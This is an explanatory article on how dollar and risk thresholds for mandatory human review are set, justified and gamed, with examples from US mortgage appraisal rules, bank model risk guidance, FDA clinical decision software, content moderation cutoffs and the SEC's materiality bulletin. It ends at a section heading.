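# How Dollar and Risk Thresholds for Mandatory Human Review Are Set and Gamed

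## What a review threshold is and what it decides

A review threshold is the value at which a rule begins to require a check by a qualified person. Below that value, a decision gets a lighter check or none. Regulators set thresholds because expert review takes time and money, and most decisions are too small or too routine to justify it. Such thresholds apply to home lending, banks' quantitative models, medical software and the moderation of online posts, and lawmakers have begun to write them into rules for AI developers.

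In American home lending, for example, a bank that lends more than $400,000 against a house must hire a licensed appraiser to value it, unless another exemption covers the loan. The eCFR's *Appraisals* (1990), part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, sets this threshold for banks under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. The other exemptions are broad, and one covers loans of any size that qualify for sale to a government-sponsored agency such as Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders.

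### The five parts

Anyone who writes a rule like this has to settle five things.

The trigger variable is the quantity or category that the rule compares with the cutoff. In the appraisal rule, it is the loan amount, not the price of the house. As a result, a $400,000 loan on a $410,000 house needs no appraiser, while a $410,000 loan on an $800,000 house does, even though the second lender has far more property to fall back on if the borrower stops paying.

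A threshold also includes a cutoff and a rule for which side the exact figure falls on. The regulation exempts home loans of "$400,000 or less", but it requires a state certified appraiser, who has passed a uniform examination, for transactions of "$1,000,000 or more". A loan of exactly $400,000 is therefore exempt, while a loan of exactly $1,000,000 needs a certified appraiser. This wording matters because borrowers like round numbers.

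Above the cutoff, the rule requires a specific kind of review. For the house, this is an appraisal, in which a state-licensed or certified appraiser follows professional standards to give a written, independent opinion of the property's market value on a given date.

For a loan below the cutoff, the bank must still obtain a fallback check that the regulation calls an evaluation. The Federal Reserve's 2010 *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, which still print an older cutoff of $250,000, list its contents: a description of the property, an estimate of its market value, the sources behind the estimate and how the bank confirmed the property's condition. An appraiser, a lending professional, an agricultural extension agent or a forester may prepare it. The bank should consider inspecting the property but doesn't have to. Some exempt loans need neither an appraisal nor an evaluation,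 such as when a business qualifies for credit on its cash flow alone and the bank takes a lien on a building only as an extra precaution, according to the Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Appraisal Regulations*.

The last part, and the easiest to overlook, is the rule for what counts as one case. The 2010 guidelines give the example of a single loan on seven commercial properties in different markets, two worth more than the cutoff and five worth less. The bank needs two appraisals and five evaluations. If the agencies counted by loan, all seven properties would need appraisals, because the loan as a whole exceeds the cutoff. The same difficulty arises with renewals. A bank that renews a loan without advancing new money, apart from closing costs, needs only an evaluation, whatever the loan's size. When a borrower who owes $2.5 million refinances for $2.8 million, the extra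 $300,000 is new money, and the bank must order an appraisal if the market or the property has changed enough to threaten the bank's security.

These rules set only a minimum. A bank may still order an appraisal for a $200,000 loan, and the Federal Reserve's guidelines urge banks to consider one for atypical properties or for loans that are large relative to the property's value. The OCC may also require one on safety grounds. Other rules may apply to smaller loans. For "higher-priced" mortgages, which carry unusually high interest rates, federal law requires a written appraisal based on a visit inside the home, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Loans of up to $34,200 are exempt from that rule in 2026 (OCC, *Agencies Announce Dollar Thresholds for Smaller Loan Exemption from Appraisal Requirements*, 2025). A $150,000 loan can therefore be below one appraisal threshold and above another.

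### De minimis, materiality and tiers

A matter is de minimis when it is too small to be worth the cost of applying a rule, and is therefore exempt. The phrase comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The $400,000 threshold is de minimis in this sense. Congress allowed the banking agencies to set it on two conditions (Federal Register, 2019). The agencies must determine in writing that the level does not threaten the safety and soundness of financial institutions, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must agree that it gives home buyers reasonable protection.

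Something is material if its size, its nature or both make it important enough to affect a decision or outcome. Bank supervisors apply this idea to quantitative models, the statistical tools banks use to estimate such things as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business depends on its output. Exposure can be measured, for example by the size of a loan portfolio, while purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that covers a small portfolio may still be material if the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement.

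De minimis and materiality tests are easy to confuse because both let small things through. The de minimis test for a loan is based on the harm it could do relative to the cost of checking it, while the materiality test for a model is based on its possible errors relative to the decisions that depend on it, regardless of the cost of checking. Whether something counts as small also depends on the standpoint. A $390,000 mortgage is de minimis for bank safety, but it may be the largest debt the borrower ever takes on.

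Regulators usually set a de minimis figure in advance and publish it, whereas the firm subject to the rule often judges materiality itself. The Federal Reserve guidance, for example, lets each bank decide whether a model is immaterial.

Small cases also add up. A hundred loans of $390,000 come to $39 million of lending that no licensed appraiser had to look at. For models, the guidance recommends that banks assess risk in aggregate as well as individually, since several models may share the same data or mistaken assumption.

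A tier is one of several risk classes, each with its own duties. A single cutoff makes two tiers, and many rules have more. Under the eCFR text on home lending, an evaluation is enough for loans up to $400,000. Above that, a licensed appraiser is enough for an ordinary house, but an atypical one requires a certified appraiser. From $1 million up, every appraisal requires a certified appraiser.

### Four kinds of trigger

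A dollar amount is the simplest trigger for review. It is written in the loan contract, an examiner can verify it in a minute, and it is somewhat related to the most a lender can lose. It doesn't measure anything else, so the appraisal regulation needs an extra provision for atypical property.

Other rules depend on the size of the institution. The model guidance is "expected to be most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces the guidance to national banks, adds that it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many models, complex models, or activities outside ordinary community banking. Because an asset threshold applies to all of a bank's models at once, the same credit model can fall within the guidance at one bank and outside it at a smaller competitor.

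A risk category is a description, with no number in it. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises clinicians does not. The software function must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments.
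- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

When a threshold has no number, disputes are about what its words mean. The FDA treats a continuous glucose monitor's repeated readings as a "pattern", so software that analyses them remains a device. A blood pressure reading from a routine clinic visit generally does not count as a pattern.

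Online platforms base review thresholds on confidence scores. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each post a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely it is to belong to a category such as hate speech. Commonly, the software automatically removes posts that score above an upper cutoff, leaves up those below a lower one, and sends the posts in between, where it is least sure, to a person. The score doesn't account for harm. A suspected threat of violence and a suspected advertisement for fake watches may both score 0.6, even though a mistake about the threat would do far more harm.

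### Who does the reviewing

"Human review" means a different person in each field, with different powers.

An appraiser holds a state credential and must not have any interest in the property or the loan. The bank or its agent must hire the appraiser, because a valuation ordered by the borrower does not satisfy the regulation. The appraiser gives an opinion of value, and the bank still decides whether to lend.

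Model validation is an independent check that a bank's model is sound and works as intended. Validators need no licence and may be the bank's own employees. The Federal Reserve guidance describes them as people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it first. The duty to validate is also weaker than the duty to get an appraisal, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

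Who reviews a medical software function depends on whether it counts as a device. If it does, the FDA can require clearance or approval before sale, in which case agency staff examine the maker's evidence about the product in general. If the function meets the four criteria, it is not a device, and a clinician checks it at the point of use, one patient at a time. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists, dentists, psychologists and technologists as health care professionals along with physicians. The clinician's judgement would ordinarily be called the human review, but here it is the fallback when FDA device review does not apply.

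Content moderators are employees or contractors who apply a platform's policy, usually quickly and without a professional licence. Their decision directly determines whether a post stays up. The platform writes the policy, sets the cutoffs and pays the reviewers.

| Field | Trigger variable | Cutoff | Review required | Fallback check | One case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | Loan amount | Above $400,000 | Licensed or certified appraiser | Evaluation, no licence needed | One loan on a 1-to-4 family property |
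| Bank models | Exposure and purpose; bank's total assets | Bank's own judgement of materiality; $30 billion in assets | Independent validator (recommended, not binding) | Identify the model and monitor it | One model, plus all models together |
| Medical software | Intended use | Failure of any of four criteria | FDA oversight as a device | Clinician's own review | One software function |
| Content moderation | Confidence score | A band that the platform sets | Content moderator | Automatic removal, or no action | One post |

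### Why a sharp line invites gaming

A $400,001 loan is not measurably riskier for a bank than a $400,000 loan, but it can require an appraisal where the smaller loan needs only an evaluation. For example, if an appraisal costs $600 more than an evaluation, a buyer who wants to borrow $402,000 can save $600 by adding $2,000 to the down payment, which brings the loan down to the cutoff. The extra $2,000 becomes equity in the house. In general, getting under a cutoff is worthwhile whenever the change costs less than the review would. A more expensive review therefore draws in cases from further above the cutoff, while cases whose numbers are expensive to change stay above it.

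The temptation to avoid review matters more because the party that would face the review often produces the number that triggers it, or has a large say in it. Borrowers and banks agree on loan amounts. Banks rate the materiality of their own models. The FDA's criteria depend on what a software function is "intended" to do, and the maker designs the function and describes its use. Platforms can shorten their moderators' queue by narrowing the band of scores that leads to review, and a user who wants to keep a post up can reword it until the classifier scores it lower. Total assets are harder to adjust than any of these, although a bank just under $30 billion can postpone an acquisition.

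A party that cannot reduce a total can sometimes avoid review by splitting or arranging its activity so that each part falls below the cutoff. Regulators call this structuring, and whether it works depends on the rule for what counts as one case. Many cases near a cutoff are innocent, however. A family that borrows $399,000 may need exactly that amount, and its file would look the same as that of a family that trimmed its loan to avoid an appraiser. Investigators therefore look for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the cutoff, which is visible only across many files.

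## How a cutoff is calculated and justified

The calculation behind a monetary cutoff compares the cost of a review with the average loss it prevents. Regulators usually give other reasons for the figures they choose, and some of those reasons are more consistent with this calculation than others.

### A cutoff for loans

Suppose a bank lends V dollars against a house. In a bad case, the house turns out to be worth much less than the bank believed and the borrower defaults. Bad cases happen with probability p, and each costs the bank a fraction k of the loan, so the expected loss (the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost) is p × k × V. An appraiser spots a share r of the bad cases in time for the bank to refuse the loan or lend less. A review therefore prevents an average loss of p × r × k × V, and it is worth its cost c when

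p × r × k × V > c

Dividing both sides by p × r × k gives the loan size at which review begins to pay:

V* = c / (p × r × k)

If a review costs $500, 2% of loans are bad, review catches 25% of those and a bad loan loses 20% of its value, then p × r × k is 0.001. Review therefore saves an average of one dollar for every thousand lent, and the cutoff V* is $500,000. On a $300,000 loan the bank would spend $500 to save $300, while on a $900,000 loan the same $500 would save $900. These inputs are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and the cutoff is sensitive to all of them.

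| What changes | c | p | r | k | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500 | 2% | 25% | 20% | $500,000 |
| Review gets cheaper | $250 | 2% | 25% | 20% | $250,000 |
| Reviewers catch less | $500 | 2% | 12.5% | 20% | $1,000,000 |
| Review gets cheaper and much worse | $250 | 2% | 5% | 20% | $1,250,000 |
| Bad loans become more common | $500 | 4% | 25% | 20% | $250,000 |
| Bad loans lose less | $500 | 2% | 25% | 10% | $1,000,000 |

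A cheaper review does not always justify a lower cutoff. If the fee halves but reviewers catch only a fifth as many bad loans, the cutoff should rise.

Most real rules leave a fallback check in place below the cutoff, so c and r should measure only what the full review adds to that check. For home loans, c is the price of an appraisal minus the price of an evaluation. Public commenters on the 2019 appraisal rule disagreed about that difference, according to the Federal Register. One cited a survey with a median appraisal fee of $450. Another said that evaluations cost about $100 less than appraisals, and a third put them at 20 to 50 percent of the appraisal price. The saving on a $450 appraisal is therefore between $100 and $360. If an appraiser catches ten more of every hundred bad loans than an evaluator does, with p and k as before, V* is $250,000 at the low end and $900,000 at the high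 end. The choice of fee estimate alone could therefore support either the old cutoff or one more than twice as high as the new one.

Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads bank statements and invoices, bases the condition on the errors that remain after review. Review is worthwhile when the drop in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of reviewing. In the loan example, review cuts the rate of bad loans from 2% to 1.5%, so the expected saving on a $100,000 loss is $500, which equals the fee. If reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, the error rate doesn't drop, and review isn't justified for a loan of any size.

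The cutoff also depends on whose losses count. If including the home buyer's losses raises k from 20% to 30%, V* falls from $500,000 to about $333,000, so a regulator who cares about buyers should set a lower cutoff than a bank would choose for itself.

### Two cutoffs for a classifier

Software that moderates posts can make two different mistakes: it can leave up a violation or remove something harmless. Let s be the confidence score, and assume it is calibrated, meaning that 60% of the posts that score 0.6 really are violations. Say a missed violation costs 10, a wrongful removal costs 20 and a review costs 1, and the reviewer is always right. The platform then has three options for each post, with these expected costs:

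- Leave it up: 10 × s
- Take it down: 20 × (1 − s)
- Send it to a person: 1

Leaving the post up has the lowest expected cost when 10 × s is less than 1, which means a score below 0.10. Taking it down has the lowest expected cost when 20 × (1 − s) is less than 1, which means a score above 0.95. A person should review everything in between. For example, a post that scores 0.6 has an expected cost of 6 if left up, 8 if taken down and 1 if reviewed.

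As review becomes more expensive, the band narrows from both sides. In this example it disappears when a review costs 6.67, because both cutoffs then meet at 0.67 and the software may as well decide alone. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves this result for medical decisions, also assuming a calibrated score and an error-free reviewer. The method comes from a rule Chow published in 1970 for errors of equal cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for an error that costs 1 and a review that costs c. A person should see every case with a probability between c and 1 − c, such as between 0.2 and 0.8 when c = 0.2.

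Doctors reason the same way about tests. Pauker and Kassirer defined a testing threshold, below which a doctor rules out the disease without a test, and a test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor treats without one. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies both thresholds to tuberculosis and shows how a test's accuracy affects them.

The cutoffs depend on the harm at stake, so one pair can't suit every kind of post. If missing a threat of violence costs 200 instead of 10, the lower cutoff for threats drops from 0.10 to 0.005. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied similarly unequal costs to a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, setting a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With those costs, an expert should check a "safe" prediction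 if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" prediction only if that chance exceeds 33%.

The formula also accounts for reviewers who make mistakes, by adding the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of review. If the content reviewers above are right 90% of the time, regardless of the post, the band shrinks from 0.10–0.95 to about 0.27–0.89. Sending cases to people improves overall accuracy only if the people are more accurate than the software on those cases. In the river test, people had to be right about 93% of the time to break even.

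All of this assumes that a score is a true probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates from data, as they are in practice. Costly errors make the problem worse because they lower the cutoff to probabilities that are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues had 1,195 days of data to estimate risks near 1%. Their more elaborate risk model ranked the program's errors slightly better than the program's plain confidence score did. However, it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% under Chow's rule, and cost more overall (0.567 against 0.416 per day). The elaborate model beat Chow's rule on six of twelve prediction programs.

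Some organisations cap the error rate regardless of review costs. Showing that software meets a low cap takes a lot of testing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing with 95% confidence that software errs less than once in a thousand cases requires about 2,995 independent, error-free cases. Invoices from one supplier share a layout, so they don't count as independent.

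### When there are too few reviewers

Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. No platform of that size can review every post that the formula would send to a person. The best response is to review the posts where human review saves the most. In the example, those are the posts with scores nearest 0.67, where the software's best guess costs the most. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

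| Reviews available | Scores sent to people | Total cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (software removes above 0.67) | 33,333 |
| 2,000 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 23,333 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 16,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.27 to 0.87 | 11,333 |
| 8,500 | 0.10 to 0.95 | 9,250 |

In the table, the first 2,000 reviews save 10,000 and the last 2,500 save about 2,100. Yu and colleagues prove that returns always diminish if the platform reviews the cases with the largest expected saving first. When the platform is understaffed, with only 4,000 reviews available, a post that scores just under 0.40 stays up at an expected cost of almost 4, although a review would cost 1.

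*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead fixes which cases go to people and derives the highest review price at which sending them still beats software with a single cutoff. For the 0.10–0.95 band and evenly spread scores, that price is about 3.8. It is lower than 6.67 because a fixed band includes many posts that the software would usually get right.

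Scores are seldom spread evenly. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, found that their record-matching software gave most pairs a score near 0 or near 1, which leaves few borderline cases. They show that if false matches and missed matches are equally harmful, a team that can review only some cases should review those with scores nearest 0.5. In their simulations, moving the lower cutoff changed the number of true matches found, while moving the upper one hardly changed it. That result is little help in choosing an upper cutoff, because it doesn't count the false matches that an upper cutoff is meant to prevent.

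Reviewer numbers and post volumes also change from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) says that platforms typically use two fixed cutoffs, so the queue overloads in busy periods, and in quiet ones reviewers have spare time while the software makes avoidable mistakes. The paper proposes sending a post to review when the expected loss from the software's decision exceeds an estimate of the delay the post would add, based on how many similar posts are waiting. The cutoffs then move with the queue, and in the paper's simulations this did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. Facebook has also used simulation to choose cutoffs. *QUEST* (2021) describes a model of Facebook's review queues in which a post's type, views so far and score together determine whether a person checks it.

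### The reasons regulators give

When the American banking agencies raised the home-loan cutoff from $250,000 to $400,000, they relied partly on the rise in prices since 1994. The formula supports some adjustment for inflation, but not for house prices. V* doubles if appraisal fees double and nothing else changes, but it stays the same if only house prices double. In that case more loans should exceed the cutoff, because more money is at risk on each. The cutoff should therefore be indexed to appraisal fees, with consumer prices as a rough substitute. Two commenters objected that the $250,000 starting figure was arbitrary or improper, and indexing does carry forward any error in the original number. The agencies answered in the Federal Register that $250,000 had not endangered banks in practice. They declined to adjust the cutoff automatically, partly because the law requires them to weigh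 the safety of any increase.

Another common reason is relief from regulatory burden. The agencies estimated that the change would exempt another 214,000 loans a year, worth $68 billion. If each evaluation costs $225 less than an appraisal, lenders would save about $48 million. Under the earlier assumptions (2% of loans are bad, appraisals catch ten more of every hundred bad loans, and each loses 20%), appraisals on those loans would have prevented about $27 million of losses, less than the saving. If 4% of loans were bad, appraisals would have prevented $54 million, more than the saving. A saving in fees therefore can't justify a cutoff unless it is weighed against the added losses. The agencies also found that large lenders had ordered appraisals on 74% of the already exempt loans they kept. If lenders do the same with newly exempt loans, both the savings and the added losses will be smaller.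 Lenders may have thought the appraisals were worth the money, though some wanted to keep the option of selling the loans.

Lawmakers often want to reduce the burden on small firms in particular. Bradford (2004) notes in *Does Size Matter?* that two federal statutes require American agencies to consider exemptions or lighter standards for small businesses. The formula partly supports this, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for small and large firms, while the harm the rule prevents usually grows with firm size.

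A shortage of reviewers raises c by increasing fees and delaying closings, which justifies a higher cutoff where the shortage exists. Congress took this approach in 2018, when it exempted rural loans under $400,000 if the bank keeps the loan and has contacted at least three appraisers without finding one available in reasonable time. The 2019 increase applied everywhere, although several commenters denied that there was a shortage outside rural areas, and some blamed the low fees that appraisal management companies offer. The agencies rejected local cutoffs as too complicated.

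The agencies relied on aggregate write-off rates and their experience of supervising banks. The share of home loans that banks wrote off did not rise after the agencies lifted the appraisal cutoff from $100,000 to $250,000 in 1994, and it stayed roughly level until 2007. The agencies blamed the surge from 2008 to 2013 mainly on weak lending standards. The 1994 change was also larger than the 2019 change. It left 77% of the dollar volume of these loans exempt, against an estimated 35% after 2019. But write-off rates mostly measure p × k, the average loss on all loans, and are weak evidence about r, the share of bad loans that an appraiser would have caught. Commenters asked the agencies to compare foreclosures on loans with appraisals and loans with evaluations, which would have tested r more directly.

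Rounding the cutoff is the easiest choice to justify. Reviewing a loan near V* costs about as much as it saves, so a small error in the cutoff does little harm. If V* is $500,000 and the regulator sets the cutoff at $400,000, the most it can waste on a loan is $100, by requiring a $500 review that saves $400. The maximum waste per loan grows as the cutoff moves further from V*, and reaches $400 at a cutoff of $100,000.

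### Bright lines and case-by-case standards

A regulator could do without a number and tell banks to order an appraisal whenever it is prudent. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the classic economic analysis of this choice. Regulators decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an official or court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when judging what they did. A good rule is expensive to work out, but this has to happen only once, while everyone who applies a standard has to work out what it means for the case at hand. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often. Suppose a numerical cutoff costs $9 million more to develop than a vague instruction and saves $45 of staff time and argument on each loan. It would pay for itself after 200,000 loans, and American banks made about 1.3 million loans of the relevant kind in 2017. It is also easier for people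 to learn what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

The usual objection to a bright line is that it gets many individual cases wrong. The $500,000 cutoff assumes that every loan has a 2% chance of going bad. Review is worth its cost from $125,000 for a borrower with an 8% chance, but only from $2 million for one with a 0.5% chance. A single cutoff therefore exempts some risky small loans from review and requires it for some safe large ones. Kaplow answers that how detailed a law is and when its content is set are separate questions. A regulator can publish several cutoffs in advance, one for each kind of loan, and accept the extra complexity.

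A published line also changes what people do, and adding detail doesn't prevent this. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, discuss the problem for value added tax, which a trader owes on all sales once turnover passes a threshold. Some firms near the line shrink to stay below it, some under-report and some hide altogether, but a well-known formula for the best threshold assumes that firms have a fixed size and report it honestly. The V* formula makes the same assumption about loans. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that small firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm because they are exempt, and that an exemption draws harmful activity towards them. In the V* formula, this means that p below the line depends on where the line is. In an earlier version of that work, Kaplow finds that higher regulatory costs do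 not always call for a higher exemption, whereas V* always rises with c.

### The 5% rule in accounting

Accountants have used both a general standard, that a company's accounts need to be correct only in material respects, and a numeric cutoff. Under a common rule of thumb, an error of less than 5%, often measured against net income, was not material unless something egregious such as self-dealing was involved. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call them immaterial, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

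The SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999. It accepts 5% as a first step but says that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The test is whether a reasonable person would be likely to care about the error. The bulletin's example is a set of errors that together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by two cents. If the true figure is 50 cents and analysts expected 52, the error hides the company's missed target even though it is under 5%.

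Other small errors may be material because they turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, keep the company within the terms of a loan, trigger a manager's bonus or conceal an illegal transaction. A small error is also harder to excuse in an item that the company can measure exactly than in an estimate.

Intent does not automatically make an error material, but it can be strong evidence of materiality, because managers who deliberately shift earnings presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. SAB 99 adds that investors would generally consider it significant if a company made a practice of misstating earnings by just under a percentage threshold. Under the bulletin, deliberately keeping a misstatement at 4.9% counts against the company, even though that amount would pass a pure 5% rule.

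Companies must consider errors individually and together, and they can't use one to cancel another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged. Small recurring errors can also become material as they build up over the years.

Deliberate small errors can be unlawful even when they are immaterial, because a separate law requires companies to keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail. The staff do not expect a company to spend heavily on correcting a trivial error, but they think leaving one uncorrected is unlikely to be reasonable when the fix is cheap.

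SAB 99 is a staff interpretation, not a formal Commission rule. The SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said in the SEC's announcement that it contained nothing new. But a legal commentary, Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality*, predicted that audit costs would rise because auditors could no longer dismiss an error just by comparing two numbers. Under SAB 99, a company may also argue that an error above 5% is immaterial in its circumstances.

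## Real estate appraisal: loan size and appraisal waivers

American home lending has two thresholds for requiring an appraisal. For loans that banks keep, federal regulators set a cutoff based on the loan amount, which they have changed twice in three decades. For loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will buy, the two companies use software to decide, for each application, whether an appraiser needs to value the house. The companies can change the software whenever they like, and lenders can find out what it accepts by submitting applications.

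### Title XI and its exemption test

The dollar cutoff comes from Title XI of the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed. Title XI requires an appraisal for every "federally related transaction". A real estate deal is federally related if a regulated institution takes part and the deal needs an appraiser, and the banking agencies decide which deals need one. A loan below the cutoff is therefore outside Title XI.

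A dollar exemption must be safe for banks and have the consumer bureau's agreement. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added the second condition, and the 2019 increase was the first change to the residential cutoff under it. Unlike the V* formula, neither condition compares the price of an appraisal with the loss it prevents. The safety condition is also fairly easy to meet for home loans, because no single home loan can make a bank fail. According to the 2019 rule in the Federal Register, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated that home loans between $250,000 and $400,000 came to about 4% of the assets of the small banks it supervises.

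The agencies first set the residential cutoff at $100,000, in rules issued between 1990 and 1992. They raised it to $250,000 in June 1994 and to $400,000 in October 2019. Commercial real estate has had a separate $500,000 cutoff since 2018. A third cutoff, $1 million, applies to business loans secured by property when repayment does not depend on selling or renting out that property. The higher figure makes sense because the bank expects to be repaid from the firm's business income and would need the property only if the business failed.

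These cutoffs apply to each loan even when loans are sold in bulk. A bank that buys a pool of a hundred mortgages compares each mortgage with the cutoff, regardless of the pool's size.

Federal law sets no uniform standard for evaluations, the fallback check for loans below the appraisal threshold. However, federal independence rules forbid anyone to coerce or bribe a person who values a borrower's main home, whether in an appraisal or an evaluation, and the lender must give the borrower a copy of either one. An evaluation may draw on an automated valuation model, a program that estimates a house's price from sales records and property data. The FDIC estimated that a bank takes ten minutes on average to review an evaluation and forty to review an appraisal.

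Appraisers have long objected to this arrangement, partly because it shuts them out. The profession's standards treat any opinion of value by an appraiser as an appraisal, so in all but 15 states an appraiser who wants to sell a cheaper evaluation must still do the work of a full appraisal. Appraisal Institute's *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026), a letter from five appraisers' organisations to the banking agencies, makes this complaint. It adds that nobody disciplines bad evaluators and that evaluations often come from staff of institutions with an interest in the deal.

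### Where $400,000 came from

In 2019, the agencies estimated what a house that sold for $250,000 in mid-1994 would have cost in later years. They used house price indexes from Case-Shiller and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and also looked at consumer prices.

To the nearest thousand dollars, the Federal Register gives these results:

| Index | 2006 | 2011 | 2019 |
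|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Shiller house prices | $579,000 | $445,000 | $644,000 |
| FHFA house prices | $512,000 | $415,000 | $621,000 |
| Consumer prices | $341,000 | $380,000 | $429,000 |

The same starting point could justify any threshold from about $341,000 to $644,000, depending on the year and the index. The agencies proposed $400,000, which approximated prices in December 2011, the bottom of the latest housing cycle. They called this conservative because lenders face falling prices as well as rising ones. The figure was also roughly in line with the rise in consumer prices. One commenter who wanted a higher figure asked why the agencies had not carried the 2011 value forward to the present, as they had when they raised the commercial cutoff a year earlier. Other commenters wanted $500,000, $100,000, or no exemption at all.

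The proposed increase drew more than 560 comments. Lenders, their trade associations and state bank regulators mostly supported it, while appraisers and consumer groups mostly opposed it.

The agencies analysed 2017 data on mortgages that regulated banks had made and not sold to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government programme. Raising the cutoff to $400,000 increased the exempt share from 56% to 72% of these loans and from 20% to 35% of their dollar value. The newly exempt loans averaged about $318,000, and those that still needed an appraisal averaged about $805,000. Both measures matter because the two legal conditions protect different parties. Dollar value is the better guide to bank safety, but the share of loans matters more for home buyers, and about one in six of these borrowers lost the guarantee of an appraisal.

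The 214,000 newly exempt loans were only 3% of the home loans that American lenders reported for 2017, because other exemptions already covered most of the rest. The agencies admitted that they could not tell which of the loans that banks kept would have qualified for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Loans that qualified were already exempt, so the estimate is probably somewhat high.

A single national threshold also affects regions unevenly. In rural areas, the share of loans that were exempt rose from 82% to 91%. One commenter counted only 17 metropolitan areas where the median single-family house sold for more than $400,000, so in most of the country the typical buyer's loan now falls below the threshold.

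Opponents argued that buyers of cheaper houses were the wrong group to exempt. These buyers are more likely to have low incomes or be buying for the first time, and they often put most of their savings into the down payment. Some supporters replied that an appraisal doesn't protect a buyer much, because it usually arrives after the buyer has signed a contract at a fixed price. The agencies relied on their experience with evaluations since 1994 and pointed out that the separate rule for higher-priced mortgages still requires an appraisal for some of the riskiest borrowers.

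### The loss evidence and the savings

The agencies based their safety finding mainly on flat write-off rates after the 1994 increase. Among small banks under the FDIC, annual write-offs stayed between 0.01% and 0.09% of home loans through 2007, and from 2008 to 2013 they ranged from 0.03% to 0.55%. Critics objected that these totals include loans above the cutoff and loans that were exempt for other reasons.

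The critics have the stronger argument. The 2019 change newly exempted 14% of the dollar volume. Suppose losses on those loans rose by a fifth because evaluators missed problems that appraisers would have caught. If all loans had started with the same loss rate, total write-offs would rise by less than 3%, for example from 0.050% to 0.051%. That increase would be undetectable in a series that moves between 0.01% and 0.09% in ordinary years. Flat write-offs do rule out a disaster, which is more or less what the legal test covers.

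The agencies also read their examiners' reports from 2017 and 2018, which criticised both appraisals and evaluations. They concluded that the amount and nature of the criticism did not justify keeping the old cutoff. They gave no counts, so an outsider can't check whether evaluations drew more criticism than appraisals.

The saving to banks was tiny. The FDIC estimated that an average small bank would make about 15 newly exempt loans a year and save half an hour of review time on each, for a total of 7.5 hours, or $519.15 a year. Most of the benefit goes to borrowers, who usually pay the appraisal fee. The FDIC put their saving at between 0.12% and 0.29% of the median home price. "Regulatory burden" is a slightly odd term for a cost that falls mainly on the bank's customers, although delay burdens both. One commenter estimated that an evaluation takes one to five days and an appraisal takes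 five to twenty-one.

### What lenders do below the line

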